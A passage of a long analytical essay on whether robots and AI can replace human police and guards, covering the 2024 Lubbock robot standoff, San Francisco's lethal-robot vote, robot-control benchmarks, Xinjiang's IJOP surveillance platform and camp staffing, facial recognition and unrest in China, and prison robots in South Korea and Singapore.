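On 18 September 2024, officers went to a Days Inn in Lubbock to arrest Felix Delarosa, 39, for tampering with the electronic monitor he wore on parole. TheBlaze's *High-tech hero*, which draws on local television station KCBD, gives the fullest account. Officials said Delarosa fired at the officers from his room, then fired again while negotiators from the county sheriff's SWAT team tried to persuade him to come out. A sheriff's sniper shot back and reportedly hit him. KFI AM 640's *Texas Man Shoots At Police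 Robot; Robot Dodges Bullet, Teargases Him* (2024) reports that police sent in a robot because they knew he was still armed.

The robot belonged to the Lubbock Regional Bomb Squad, and a human operator steered it throughout. According to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*, Delarosa threw a sheet over it, and the operator shook the sheet off and put tear gas into the room. He also shot at the robot, according to TheBlaze. Several minutes later he crawled out through the broken window, and the operator drove the robot on top of him. It stayed there until officers could grab him, the local radio station KFYO reported. The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas* says the SWAT team then brought him to an ambulance. The standoff had lasted nearly two hours.

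By the time the robot touched Delarosa, he reportedly had a bullet wound, had been breathing tear gas for several minutes and was on the ground, so TheBlaze overstated its role in writing that it had incapacitated him "singlehandedly". The robot brought gas to a window that the armed man was covering, and then held him down with its weight. That may have saved an officer's life. In July 2021 a gunman in nearby Levelland killed Josh Bartlett, the commander of the same sheriff's SWAT team, and wounded four other officers, according to KTTZ's *Lubbock County SWAT Sergeant Killed, Four More Officers Wounded In Levelland Standoff* (2021).

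The Lubbock police had more left to do after the robot had done its part than the Dallas police did. The operation against Johnson ended with the explosion, but officers in Lubbock still had to seize Delarosa, who was wounded, and get him to hospital and then to jail. Lubbock doesn't prove that the Dallas police could have taken Johnson alive. Delarosa was in a motel room with a large broken window, where a sniper could hit him and gas could reach him, while Johnson had a rifle and a corner to hide behind, and the police couldn't see him.

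A third case came even closer to an arrest by robot. In September 2016, two months after the Dallas killing, Los Angeles County sheriff's deputies were surrounding an armed man who was lying in a dark field. While they distracted him with noise, an operator drove a robot up behind him and used its arm to take his rifle. When he noticed that the gun was gone, he surrendered and let the deputies arrest him. The robot had removed his means of resisting without touching him.

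### San Francisco votes twice

The Dallas police had improvised. Currie Myers, a retired Kansas sheriff quoted in the Texas Tribune, thought the use of the robot reasonable but said departments now needed guidelines. Six years later, San Francisco tried to write guidelines of its own. A 2021 California law requires police to get approval from elected officials for military-style equipment, including robots. San Francisco's police had 17 robots, about a dozen of them working.

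Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence to the draft policy that would have barred the police from using robots to exert force on anyone. The police replaced it with one that allowed robots to kill when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and outweighed any other option. On 29 November 2022 the board approved an amended version by eight votes to three. It required officers to try or rule out alternatives first, and a senior commander to authorise each use. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might use explosives in extreme cases.

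After a week of protests and national attention, the board reversed itself on 6 December. It banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Supporters of the original policy had argued that police might face another gunman like Johnson and that a written rule was better than improvisation. Opponents feared that written permission would make killing by robot a normal option. Both arguments have some force, because a written rule that limits a practice also authorises it. The supervisors debated only whether to let robots kill, which any bomb-disposal robot with a strong enough arm could already do. They were not asked whether to let robots handcuff people, because the city had no robot able to do so.

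### The steps of an arrest

Most arrests involve the same eight steps. The table shows who carried out each step in Lubbock. The entries for restraint and search are assumptions based on normal practice, because the published accounts give few details of what happened once officers reached Delarosa.

| Step | Who did it in Lubbock |
|---|---|
| Identify the person | Officers with a warrant |
| Order him to submit | SWAT negotiators, without success |
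| Approach him | An operator, using the robot |
| Control his limbs | The robot pinned his body; officers took hold of him |
| Restrain him | SWAT officers |
| Search him | SWAT officers |
| Move him | SWAT officers, then an ambulance crew |
| Keep him alive | Medical staff |

Identifying someone mostly takes cameras and software, and machines do it well when they can see a face. A robot sent to make an arrest would also have to watch the person's hands and tell a phone from a gun in perhaps a second.

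**Giving an order** takes only a loudspeaker, but understanding the response is harder. A man who doesn't come out may be refusing, or he may be deaf, drunk, asleep, frightened or unable to speak the language. Gordon got Johnson to talk only after persuading him that Gordon was also Black.

**Approaching** means getting through doors, up stairs and past furniture while somebody may be trying to stop you. Robots with legs now climb stairs fairly well. In March 2024 the Massachusetts State Police sent a robot dog, which had no means of holding anyone, into a house in Barnstable to look for an armed man. He knocked it over, and it got back on its feet. He then knocked it over again and shot it.

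The robot in Lubbock stopped being much use when it came to **controlling the limbs**. A person can hit, kick or reach for a weapon, so officers often take one limb each. They can feel when an arm is about to twist free, often before they could see it. A machine would need a grip that tightens and loosens many times a second, enough strength to hold on, and the balance to stay upright when pulled from an unexpected direction.

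**Restraining** usually means handcuffs. An officer brings both wrists behind the back, closes a metal ring around each, checks that a fingertip fits inside and locks the rings so they cannot tighten further, because cuffs that are too tight can damage nerves. A robot would have to hit a target a few centimetres wide on a moving arm, and it would need at least one more hand to hold the other arm.

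**Searching** a person depends on touch. Officers feel through clothing for a blade in a waistband or a packet in a sock, and must tell these from a belt buckle or a seam. In the United States, the law allows police to pat someone down for weapons during a brief stop largely so that officers can protect themselves. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, suggests revising such rules for robots, because no officer's safety is at stake when a robot does the search.

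**Moving** an arrested person is easy if he walks. If he goes limp, somebody has to lift perhaps 80 kilograms without wrenching a shoulder. In 2011 the Japanese research institute RIKEN built RIBA-II, a nursing robot that could lift a patient of that weight from a bed or the floor, but its patients cooperated and a nurse guided it.

**Keeping the person alive** is part of every other step. Someone held face down with weight on the back or neck can stop breathing, and his struggle for air can look like resistance. In May 2020, George Floyd told Minneapolis police officers many times that he couldn't breathe, and one of them knelt on his neck for about nine minutes and killed him. That officer could see and hear Floyd's distress but ignored it. A machine might follow a rule to lift its weight off a person in distress more reliably than he did, but it would first need to detect distress in someone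 who is shouting, thrashing and perhaps lying.

### How hard a robot may grip

The best-known safety limits for robots that work beside people come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for factory robots. The International Organization for Standardization published it in 2016 and incorporated it into its main industrial-robot standard in 2025. The specification sets a maximum force for each part of the body, based largely on the point at which pressure starts to hurt. For contact that clamps or presses, the limit is 140 newtons on the chest, 150 on the neck, 160 (about the weight of 16 kilograms) on the forearm and wrist, and 210 on the back. Most of these limits double for a brief bump.

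A struggling adult can easily exceed them. A strong young man can bend his elbow with a torque of around 75 newton-metres. If a robot holds his wrist, about 0.25 metres from the elbow, it has to resist

F = 75 / 0.25 = 300 newtons,

which is nearly twice the limit for a wrist. Pinning someone takes more. A 100-kilogram robot resting its full weight on a man's chest presses with about 980 newtons, seven times the limit, though in practice its wheels or tracks may leave part of that weight on the ground. The reports from Lubbock don't give the robot's weight or the force on Delarosa.

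The force limits for factory robots that work near people don't bind the police. They protect workers who have agreed to stand near a robot but not to be hurt by one, whereas the law often lets an officer cause pain during an arrest. A manufacturer could ignore the limits and build a stronger robot for the police. But the limits also keep mistakes from causing serious injury. If a factory robot closes its gripper on the wrong thing, the worst result should be a bruise. A robot able to overpower a grown man could break the wrist of a teenager, or of an elderly man who had only stiffened in surprise, before anyone noticed the error. To avoid this, it would have to judge the right force for each person while that person was moving.

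Many safe robots also stop or back away when something pushes against them unexpectedly, because in a factory it may be a person's arm. A robot making an arrest would have to keep holding someone who pushed against it. Padding and wide grips would help by spreading the force over more skin, and soft straps or an inflatable cuff might be better than fingers. But even a broad, soft weight can stop a person from breathing by keeping the chest from expanding.

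The usual way to make a dangerous machine safe is to cut its power. A wheeled robot that loses power stays where it is, but a humanoid has to balance on two legs and may fall, possibly onto the person it is holding. It would need some other emergency response, such as letting go and sinking to its knees.

### What the robot tests of late 2026 measure

Robots have improved very quickly in recent months. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model practised each task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

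The tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, finding a checkmate, watering plants and carrying a box to a shelf. GPT-6.2 Astra had perfect scores on the piano, an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Gripping a sleeve with someone's arm in it is much harder than handling laundry. The real G1 is also small, about 1.3 metres tall and 35 kilograms, and its maker rates each arm for a load of only two or three kilograms, so even with perfect control it couldn't hold the man in the calculation above.

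The same month, Google DeepMind announced a new robot-control model in Parada (2026), *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Its best-known result is a 96% success rate on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. Google did not disclose how many attempts the success rate is based on or how long each took.

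A bracket stays where the robot puts it, and a robot that drops one can pick up another. An arrest is a sequence of steps, some of which can't be retried after a failure. If each of the eight steps succeeded 96% of the time, independently of the others, the whole arrest would succeed about 72% of the time (0.96⁸). This estimate is crude, because an officer or a robot can retry some steps, but it shows why a high success rate on one task is weak evidence of success on a sequence. Failures would also be more serious in an arrest, where breaking four people's arms in every hundred attempts would be a scandal, than on a production line, where four mistakes in a hundred are a nuisance.

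Robots have scored lower on tests that involve more difficult contact, but their scores are rising fast. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, while the earlier model scored zero on both tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test by the robotics company XDOF on a real two-armed robot, in which GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% over 16 tasks with 30 attempts at each. A model from two months earlier averaged 19.6%. The new model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Both skills are somewhat relevant to tying wrists and searching clothes. XDOF expects models to master its whole test before long.

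Robots' current failures may not be permanent. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that relative robot capabilities grew more than ninefold in three months, after growing 2.4-fold in the year before. If that pace holds, the company expects the best system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test within a year. It also expects each task to take minutes, which is fast enough for folding shirts but too slow for stopping a man who is reaching for a gun.

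Part of the delay comes from the language models themselves. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on letting such models steer robots, identifies slow thinking and slow internet connections as sources of lag between commands, but suggests that engineers can probably overcome both. One way around the problem is to have the language model choose the goal while a faster, specially trained controller moves the joints. In Anthropic's experiments, models mostly failed when they controlled joints directly and did much better when they supervised this kind of controller. Before a robot could restrain people this way, someone would have to train a controller for that task.

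Training a robot to restrain people would be difficult. Robots commonly learn from demonstrations in which a person steers the machine through the same task hundreds of times. For restraint, that would mean hundreds of struggles with real people, and volunteers in padded suits don't resist the way someone facing a long prison sentence does. The robot might also need a sense of force. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had assumed that inserting keys and spreading peanut butter would require one, then learned that the company Physical Intelligence had done both with cameras alone. Restraint may also prove easier than it looks, but unlike a key, a person can fight back, and the robot's own hands would block its view of much of what it was gripping.

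No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether a robot can restrain a person who resists, although police forces or manufacturers may have run private ones. A useful trial would have volunteers of different sizes try to break free. It would record how often the robot secured both wrists, how long it took, the greatest force on each part of the body and how quickly it let go when a volunteer signalled distress. Until somebody publishes such results, claims that robots can or can't make arrests are guesses based on how robots handle objects such as boxes and shirts.

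### Patrol robots in New York and China

Police have also deployed robots that patrol public places, mainly for surveillance. In September 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, introduced the K5, made by the American company Knightscope, for a trial in the Times Square subway station. It weighed about 180 kilograms, rolled on wheels and had cameras but no arms with which to restrain anyone. It couldn't climb stairs, and police officers accompanied it on its rounds. The city withdrew it in early 2024, and there is no record of it arresting anyone. In May 2025 Tokson still listed it among New York's recent deployments and counted about a dozen other police departments using the same model.

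China has gone further in giving robots routine police work. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes 15 robots that have directed traffic in Hangzhou since May 2026. Each stands 1.88 metres tall, moves its arms in time with the traffic lights and warns e-bike riders without helmets. SUPCON, the manufacturer, claims that the robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings and that helmetless riding and vehicles crossing stop lines have fallen by over 40%, but Reuters could not verify the figures. The robots can't detain a rider who ignores them. Popa (2026), in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, notes that enforcement stays with human officers, and People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes one robot working across the junction from a police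 squadron's deputy head.

A warning may be enough to get a rider to put on a missing helmet. Most riders would rather comply than argue, and some may think that a camera has recorded them. Such compliance takes little police effort, and a state can govern much ordinary behaviour this way, but the police must still deal with the people who refuse.

At a police equipment fair in Lianyungang in September 2026, the Chinese company Nexwise showed a robot dog that fires a net at someone who raises a knife. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) reports that the dog can respond on its own to more than 200 situations and that Nexwise has sold its robots to 30 Chinese cities. Police used the dog at China's National Games in 2025. Tay was in China on a programme organised by the China Public Diplomacy Association, and his article relies heavily on what exhibitors told him. It includes a photograph of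 the net landing on a "hostile subject" but does not describe the dog catching a suspect on the street.

Tokson writes that other Chinese police robots knock suspects over or fire nets. The RT-G, a ball-shaped robot of about 125 kilograms from Logon Technology, roughly fits this description. It appeared on patrol with officers in Wenzhou in December 2024 and, according to promotional accounts, carries nets and tear gas. Videos of such machines show that a net can hit a person standing in the right place, but not how often it would hit someone running or what the robot would do if it caught a bystander.

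Like Axon's proposed Taser drone, a net would help with an arrest only if officers arrived soon afterwards. It may pin a man's arms for a while, but if he has a knife, he will still be holding it and may cut himself free. The officers would also have to untangle enough of the net to handcuff him.

The Lubbock case remains the best-documented example of a robot physically holding a suspect for police, and it involved an operator, a sniper and a SWAT team. Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to robots, but they chose to comply. The Chinese patrol robots with the clearest role in arrests don't touch anyone. According to Tokson, they scan faces in public, identify people the police want and follow them until officers arrive.

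## Finding and searching people in Xinjiang

China has gone furthest in using machines to find people in Xinjiang, a north-western region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. After several attacks by Uyghur militants, the government declared a "war on terror" in 2014. From 2017 it put perhaps more than a million people into re-education camps, which it calls vocational training centres. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published leaked orders alongside a government statement that trainees could go home regularly and that no orders for detention camps existed. Those orders and a later set of hacked police files describe guarded camps where staff were to shoot people who tried to escape.

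Police found many of the detainees through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a computer system that gathers data on everyone in the region and sends officials to investigate people it flags as suspicious. IJOP is probably the most heavily automated system of repression on record, yet the government set out to hire tens of thousands of people while building it.

### How the platform flags people

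Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use with the platform and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes the results. The researchers never logged in to the central system, so they inferred how it works from the app, procurement notices and interviews.

The platform first collects data. It tracks where people go using cameras, some with facial recognition, and devices that detect nearby phones. Petrol stations record who fills up which car, and the platform draws on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officials collect much of the rest by hand. They ask people about their blood type, religion and relatives abroad, and enter the answers under each person's identity-card number. Since 2014 Xinjiang has sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies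 to visit people regularly, and a related campaign has required officials to stay in Muslim families' homes.

The software then applies rules to the data, and most of the rules Human Rights Watch found are simple. If the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, for example, the platform sends somebody to find out why. People can also attract attention by using an unusual amount of electricity, leaving their home district without permission, or being related to someone with a new phone number. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system uses anything more sophisticated.

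Even simple rules are powerful when a computer can apply them to everyone. *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019), a leaked internal notice, describes a search of 1,869,310 Uyghur users of Kuai Ya, an app for sharing files between phones. The people it picked out included 3,925 whom the authorities classed as unauthorised imams. Clerks might have needed years to do this with paper files.

Finally, the platform sends a task to an official's phone. In an electricity case, the official sees the dates and the meter reading, investigates, and picks an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation or farming. The official also decides whether the police should investigate further. A person judges each case, but only after the software has selected whom to investigate and what to ask.

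### Checkpoints and phone searches

Some of Xinjiang's checkpoints recognise people by their face, identity card or phone. When a flagged person passes, officers can receive instructions on the police app to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at a shopping mall soon after the police released him from a detention centre. Officers took him to a police station and advised him to avoid public places. After he set off another alarm at a checkpoint, he spent the next few weeks at home.

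The system can save labour. After two alarms and some questioning, Alim stayed at home without a cell or a guard to confine him, and the police could restrict a great many people this way. But he stayed because officers had come each time the alarm sounded. If nobody had come, he would probably have learned to ignore it.

People can also learn to get around the guards. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student, scanned her identity card at a mall checkpoint in the summer of 2019. An alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside. She then remembered that outside her own police precinct she was supposed to pretend she had forgotten her card and act like a rich student from China's Han majority who couldn't be bothered with mall security. The scanner had identified her correctly, but her usual trick relied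 on guards not wanting to argue with a confident Han woman.

Xinjiang has automated search more than the other three custodial tasks. A driver named Nurmuhemmet told Human Rights Watch that SWAT officers plugged his iPhone into a device at a traffic stop and gave it back five minutes later. Reading everything on a phone by hand could take days. The officers only had to stop him and make him hand over his phone. At some checkpoints, gates called "data doors" secretly record identifying numbers from people's phones as they walk through, without an officer having to stop them or take their phones.

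Searching homes and cars still takes people. Officials get instructions through the app to check flagged vehicles for forbidden items, and visiting officials typically ask whether a family owns exercise equipment. A high meter reading may mean somebody is using power tools, but an official has to go inside to see the tools.

### From a flag to a camp

Small discrepancies could lead to detention. According to a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin, an official phoned her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. Her mother said eleven years. The official said it was seven and accused her of lying, and she hung up in fright. She then used her son's identity card to get a new SIM card. Two days later the authorities detained her and her son for buying the SIM card and using it to call Aylin, who was abroad.

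*China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and criminally detained another 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that they put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and had not yet been able to deal with 5,508. These four figures add up to about 400 fewer people than the platform flagged.

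The Irish Times writes that officials considered almost everyone whom the algorithms flagged to be worthy of detention. This is roughly right for the people they had dealt with, since

(15,683 + 706) / (15,683 + 706 + 2,096) ≈ 89%.

Human checking therefore spared few people from custody. Xinjiang's leaders had ordered officials to "round up all who should be rounded up", and officials who seemed disloyal could be detained themselves. In practice, officials did more to carry out the software's selections than to correct them.

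They also struggled to keep up. More than a fifth of that week's cases were still open, though some of those people may have been abroad or otherwise unreachable. Human Rights Watch quotes an official who lamented that colleagues had worked for the platform until their eyes were red.

The best evidence on how many guards the camps needed comes from *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz 2022), which analyses documents that an anonymous hacker took from the police networks of two counties. In one of the counties, Konasheher, more than 12% of adults from ethnic minorities were in camps, detention centres or prisons in 2018. One camp there had 54 police officers and 280 auxiliaries for 3,722 detainees, or about one for every 11. Another had 331 police staff for 4,528 detainees, or about one for every 14. At those ratios, the 15,683 people whom officials sent to "education and training" in that week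 of June 2017 would have needed between 1,100 and 1,400 guards, not counting teachers, cooks or doctors.

The files also contain rules for routine tasks, which show why custody takes so many people.

| Task in the Konasheher camps | Minimum staff |
|---|---|
| Taking one detainee to hospital | 4 (two police officers, an official and a medical worker) |
| Moving one detainee to another camp | 2 |
| A ten-minute video call with family | 2, or 3 if the detainee is under "strict management" |
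| Outdoor activities | 7, including two armed police officers |

On 8 October 2018 the county planned to move 505 detainees, shackled and hooded, from one camp to another site. Moving them all at once with two escorts each would have taken 1,010 people, but the two camps together had about 665 police and auxiliaries. The plan allowed one of the two escorts to be a civilian official, and also involved traffic police and every police station along the route.

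### Police recruitment

Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, describe the growth of the region's security forces after 2014 as unprecedented. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan* cites an estimate from their work of 478 police and other security staff per 100,000 people in 2017, compared with 212 in China as a whole. The true figure was higher, because the estimate leaves out the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under central command.

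Most of the hiring came after Chen Quanguo, who had run Tibet, became Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. Over the next year the region advertised 90,866 security jobs, Zenz and Leibold reported in China Brief, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. That was nearly twelve times the number advertised in 2009, after deadly riots in the regional capital, Urumqi. About 95% of the jobs were for assistant police, mainly to staff an estimated 7,500 "convenience police stations", small street-corner posts with six to thirty staff each.

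Assistant police are contract workers with lower pay and lower entry requirements than regular officers. In theory they have no enforcement powers of their own, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State*. But most of the work after a checkpoint alarm is simple, such as stopping somebody, asking for a phone and waiting for a better-trained officer, and a government can hire people to do it quickly and cheaply.

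The recruitment and the platform were parts of the same campaign, so we can't conclude that one caused the other. Without the platform, the police might have needed more people to find the same number of suspects, or they might have found fewer suspects and needed fewer guards. Even with extraordinary surveillance technology, the government still thought it needed to recruit about 90,000 people in a year.

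The authorities also chose carefully which officers to trust. At the first Konasheher camp, 258 of the 280 auxiliaries were Uyghurs, while most of the regular officers were Han. Instructions for a camp in Tekes, the other county in the files, gave guns only to officers with Han names. The rest got batons, shields and forked poles. The app also helps superiors supervise officials. It logs an officer's location with each report and scores officials on how well they complete their tasks. An official who wanted to protect a neighbour could still mark him as harmless, but doing so would leave a record.

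### Xinjiang in 2026

The police are still buying this technology. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, finds that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. They are acquiring AI that identifies people by physical features such as their faces. The study draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). "Five Poisons" is the Chinese Communist Party's name for the groups it considers most threatening, which include Uyghurs, Tibetans and democracy activists.

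It is harder to say how many people the system now employs. Zenz notes that the first Konasheher camp had lost its visible security features by May 2019 and may have closed. That December, officials announced that all trainees had "graduated". Meanwhile, Xinjiang's courts had given many people long prison terms. Human Rights Watch's *China* (August 2026) describes a decade of repression amounting to crimes against humanity. Procurement records list what the police bought, but not how many officers respond to alerts. Nobody appears to have published staffing figures for recent years as detailed as those in the hacked files.

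### Facial recognition and unrest across China

Xinjiang is an extreme case because most Chinese police forces don't try to lock up a tenth of the adults in a county. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied the effects of facial recognition in more ordinary places. It combined data on 9,267 incidents of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with data on nearly three million government contracts. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as threats of a boycott. In 28,023 of the contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI.

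Police buy more of this technology where they expect trouble, so comparing unrest in places with more and less of it would be misleading. The economists instead used the weather, which affects unrest but is outside the police's control. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people also gather in a particular city. The economists started with 18 weather measures and used LASSO, a statistical procedure that discards weak predictors, to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. This gave them a measure of how favourable each quarter's weather was to unrest in each prefecture, an administrative area that usually contains a city and its surroundings.

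Unrest led the police to buy more facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much something varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Using only the unrest that could be predicted from the weather gave an estimate of between 0.35 and 0.38. This second estimate is somewhat fragile because it depends on how a computer randomly splits the data. The median over 100 splits was 0.24.

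They then asked whether the technology reduces later unrest. Leaving out the smaller terms, their main result is

unrest ≈ 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × AI,

where each quantity is in standard deviations from its average and "AI" is the stock that the local police had already bought. In a prefecture with an average stock, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raises unrest by 0.92. If the stock is one standard deviation above average, the increase is only 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, which is a quarter less. Beraja and colleagues write that a similar rise in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras halves the effect of the weather. Their coefficients imply slightly more than that, a fall from 0.91 to 0.34. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference.

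The evidence is good but not conclusive. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run cities. But the basic estimate for AI alone is only marginally statistically significant, though it gets stronger with some added controls. Police purchases, unlike the weather, are not close to random, so something else that tends to accompany them could explain part of the effect. Facial recognition may let police arrest organisers sooner, or it may keep people at home because they expect the cameras to identify them, and the study can't separate the two. Deterring people in this way would need far fewer officers than arresting organisers.

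Agencies that bought more facial recognition hired fewer police a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Of the study's findings, this bears most directly on whether machines replace enforcers. According to the online appendix, an increase of one standard deviation in AI contracts was associated with a fall of 0.072 standard deviations in hires. That is about six fewer people a year, or a tenth of the 59 that a prefecture hired on average. The share of desk jobs among new hires rose by between four and five percentage points. The fall in hiring is statistically weak, but both changes make sense if cameras replace some of the watching that patrol officers used to do and people are needed to deal with the results.

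These figures cover only new hires and seem to miss most assistant police. An average of 59 hires in each of 344 prefectures comes to about 20,000 a year for all of China, but Xinjiang alone advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in the year after Chen arrived. Even if many of those jobs stayed empty, the data can't include most of the people meant to staff Xinjiang's street-corner stations. A police department might hire fewer regular officers and more contract guards, and the study would record only the drop in regular hires.

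### Pei's case for labour and organisation

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on labour and on the Communist Party's ability to organise it, and that outsiders give technology too much credit. The party rebuilt its domestic security system after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, long before facial recognition worked. It has branches in universities, companies and neighbourhoods, and can assign people in each to watch others.

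Pei estimates that China has 60,000 to 100,000 specialised political police, out of roughly two million police. That is at most one for every 14,000 people in a population of 1.4 billion. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about one full-time employee for every 180 people. China can manage with so few because ordinary police stations and other institutions do much of the political policing, with help from informants. Pei puts the informants at between 0.73% and 1.1% of the population, or about 10 to 15 million people. He extrapolates from scattered local government figures, so the total is uncertain, and many informants may report little of value.

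Informants can supply information that cameras can't. A camera can recognise a woman at a protest, but a colleague may know that she proposed the protest over lunch. Police can also read messages, and language models now let them read far more than officers could. But people who know their messages may be read stop writing anything sensitive, as many former Xinjiang residents told Human Rights Watch they had done. Even in the second Konasheher camp, where guards could watch everyone, staff had recruited 446 detainees as informants, more than the 331 police who worked there.

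### Why both can be right

Pei estimated how many people the whole system uses, while the four economists estimated how hiring changes when a police department buys more facial recognition. If every prefecture hired a tenth fewer new officers, China would still have millions of police, auxiliaries and informants. Facial recognition could also replace patrol officers without replacing informants, who don't appear in the hiring data.

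The effect on labour also depends on what a government does with the people it finds. A city that only wants to prevent protests can warn a few organisers and rely on cameras to deter everyone else. It may need fewer officers, and fewer still if the cameras can issue penalties automatically. Xinjiang's leaders wanted to detain everyone who seemed suspicious. The technology probably reduced the work of finding each suspect, but by finding more of them it helped create a huge amount of work questioning, moving and guarding people.

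A better test would compare the number of people on the payroll, including contract guards, before and after a police force automates its searches, and record how many people the force detained. *AI-tocracy* has neither figure, and Pei's totals come from too few places to show how staffing changes as technology improves.

This disagreement also matters for countries that import Chinese surveillance AI. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, find that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import it after domestic unrest. If Pei is right, many of them will get less out of it than China does, because they lack a party with branches in every neighbourhood and workplace. The imports coincide with broader declines in the quality of the buyers' institutions, but a government that is already becoming more repressive might buy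 cameras for that reason, so this does not show how much the cameras help it repress people.

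## Prisons with fewer guards

Xinjiang's camps had walls, locks and cameras, and they still needed about one guard for every 11 to 14 detainees. A cell avoids the main difficulty of building a robot that can make arrests, which is controlling how hard it grips a struggling person. But people in cells still have to be looked after. Prison services in South Korea, Singapore and Britain have looked for machines to do some of this work, and have mostly automated surveillance.

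### Robot guards in Pohang

In late 2011 South Korea's justice ministry announced a trial of robot guards at a prison in Pohang. The project would cost $864,000, and the trial would run for a month from March 2012, according to *South Korean robot prison guards* (Los Angeles Times, 2011). The robots were to patrol the corridors at night, scanning the cells for suspicious activity and for injured or hostile inmates. *Robot guards being tested in South Korea* (Yirka, 2012) describes a machine with several cameras, a microphone and a speaker that could move around on its own within set areas. If it detected a problem, it alerted the human guards, who handled the problem themselves.

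The designers didn't want the robots to use force. A professor on the project told reporters that the robots were "not terminators" and that cracking down on violent prisoners was not their job. The team gave them a smile and was still trying to make them look friendlier shortly before the trial. The robots couldn't have intervened in most emergencies anyway, because they would have been in the corridor and the prisoners behind locked doors.

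Neither South Korea's Ministry of Justice nor the developers seem to have published results, and there is no sign that Korean prisons adopted the robots. One likely reason is that a ceiling camera does much of the same work for far less money and never needs charging. The ministry is still trying to spot trouble early, but it now relies on software. In July 2026 it held an international workshop on using AI to prevent security incidents and manage individual prisoners, as part of a project to build a platform for analysing prison data.

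### Singapore's "prison without guards"

Soh Wai Wah, then Singapore's commissioner of prisons, said in GovInsider's *Singapore wants a prison without guards* that he envisaged running one. He meant the phrase to be provocative and had no plan to cut staff. Officers would stop patrolling and spend the time on rehabilitation.

Singapore has since automated much of the watching in its prisons. According to Justice Trends, the prison service replaced its analogue cameras and extended coverage to all the areas that inmates often use. A system called AVATAR analyses the footage for the intense, erratic movements that suggest a fight, and sounds an alarm so that officers can rush to the scene, according to Mokhtar in *New tech system to detect prison fights, multi-use wrist tags for inmates*. HTX, the government agency that develops security technology, has built another system to help officers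 monitor what inmates do in their cells.

In September 2026 the Singapore Prison Service (2026) announced a robot called PROTECT, which, unlike the Pohang machines, carries weapons. It patrols set routes by itself and streams video to a control centre. An officer can send it to a fight and give orders through its speaker. If the inmates ignore the orders, the officer can remotely trigger an irritant spray, a very loud sound or a distracting light. The service says that officers remain fully responsible for every decision and any follow-up action. GDN Online reports that the robot is 157 centimetres tall and weighs 510 kilograms, and that a three-month trial in three institutions was due to start in October, so results are unlikely before 2027.

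Irritant spray can achieve more in a prison than tear gas did in Tirana, because two prisoners who stop fighting and back away are still in custody, so dispersing them comes closer to controlling them. The spray is also more dangerous in a prison, since it lingers indoors and people locked in nearby cells can't get away from it.

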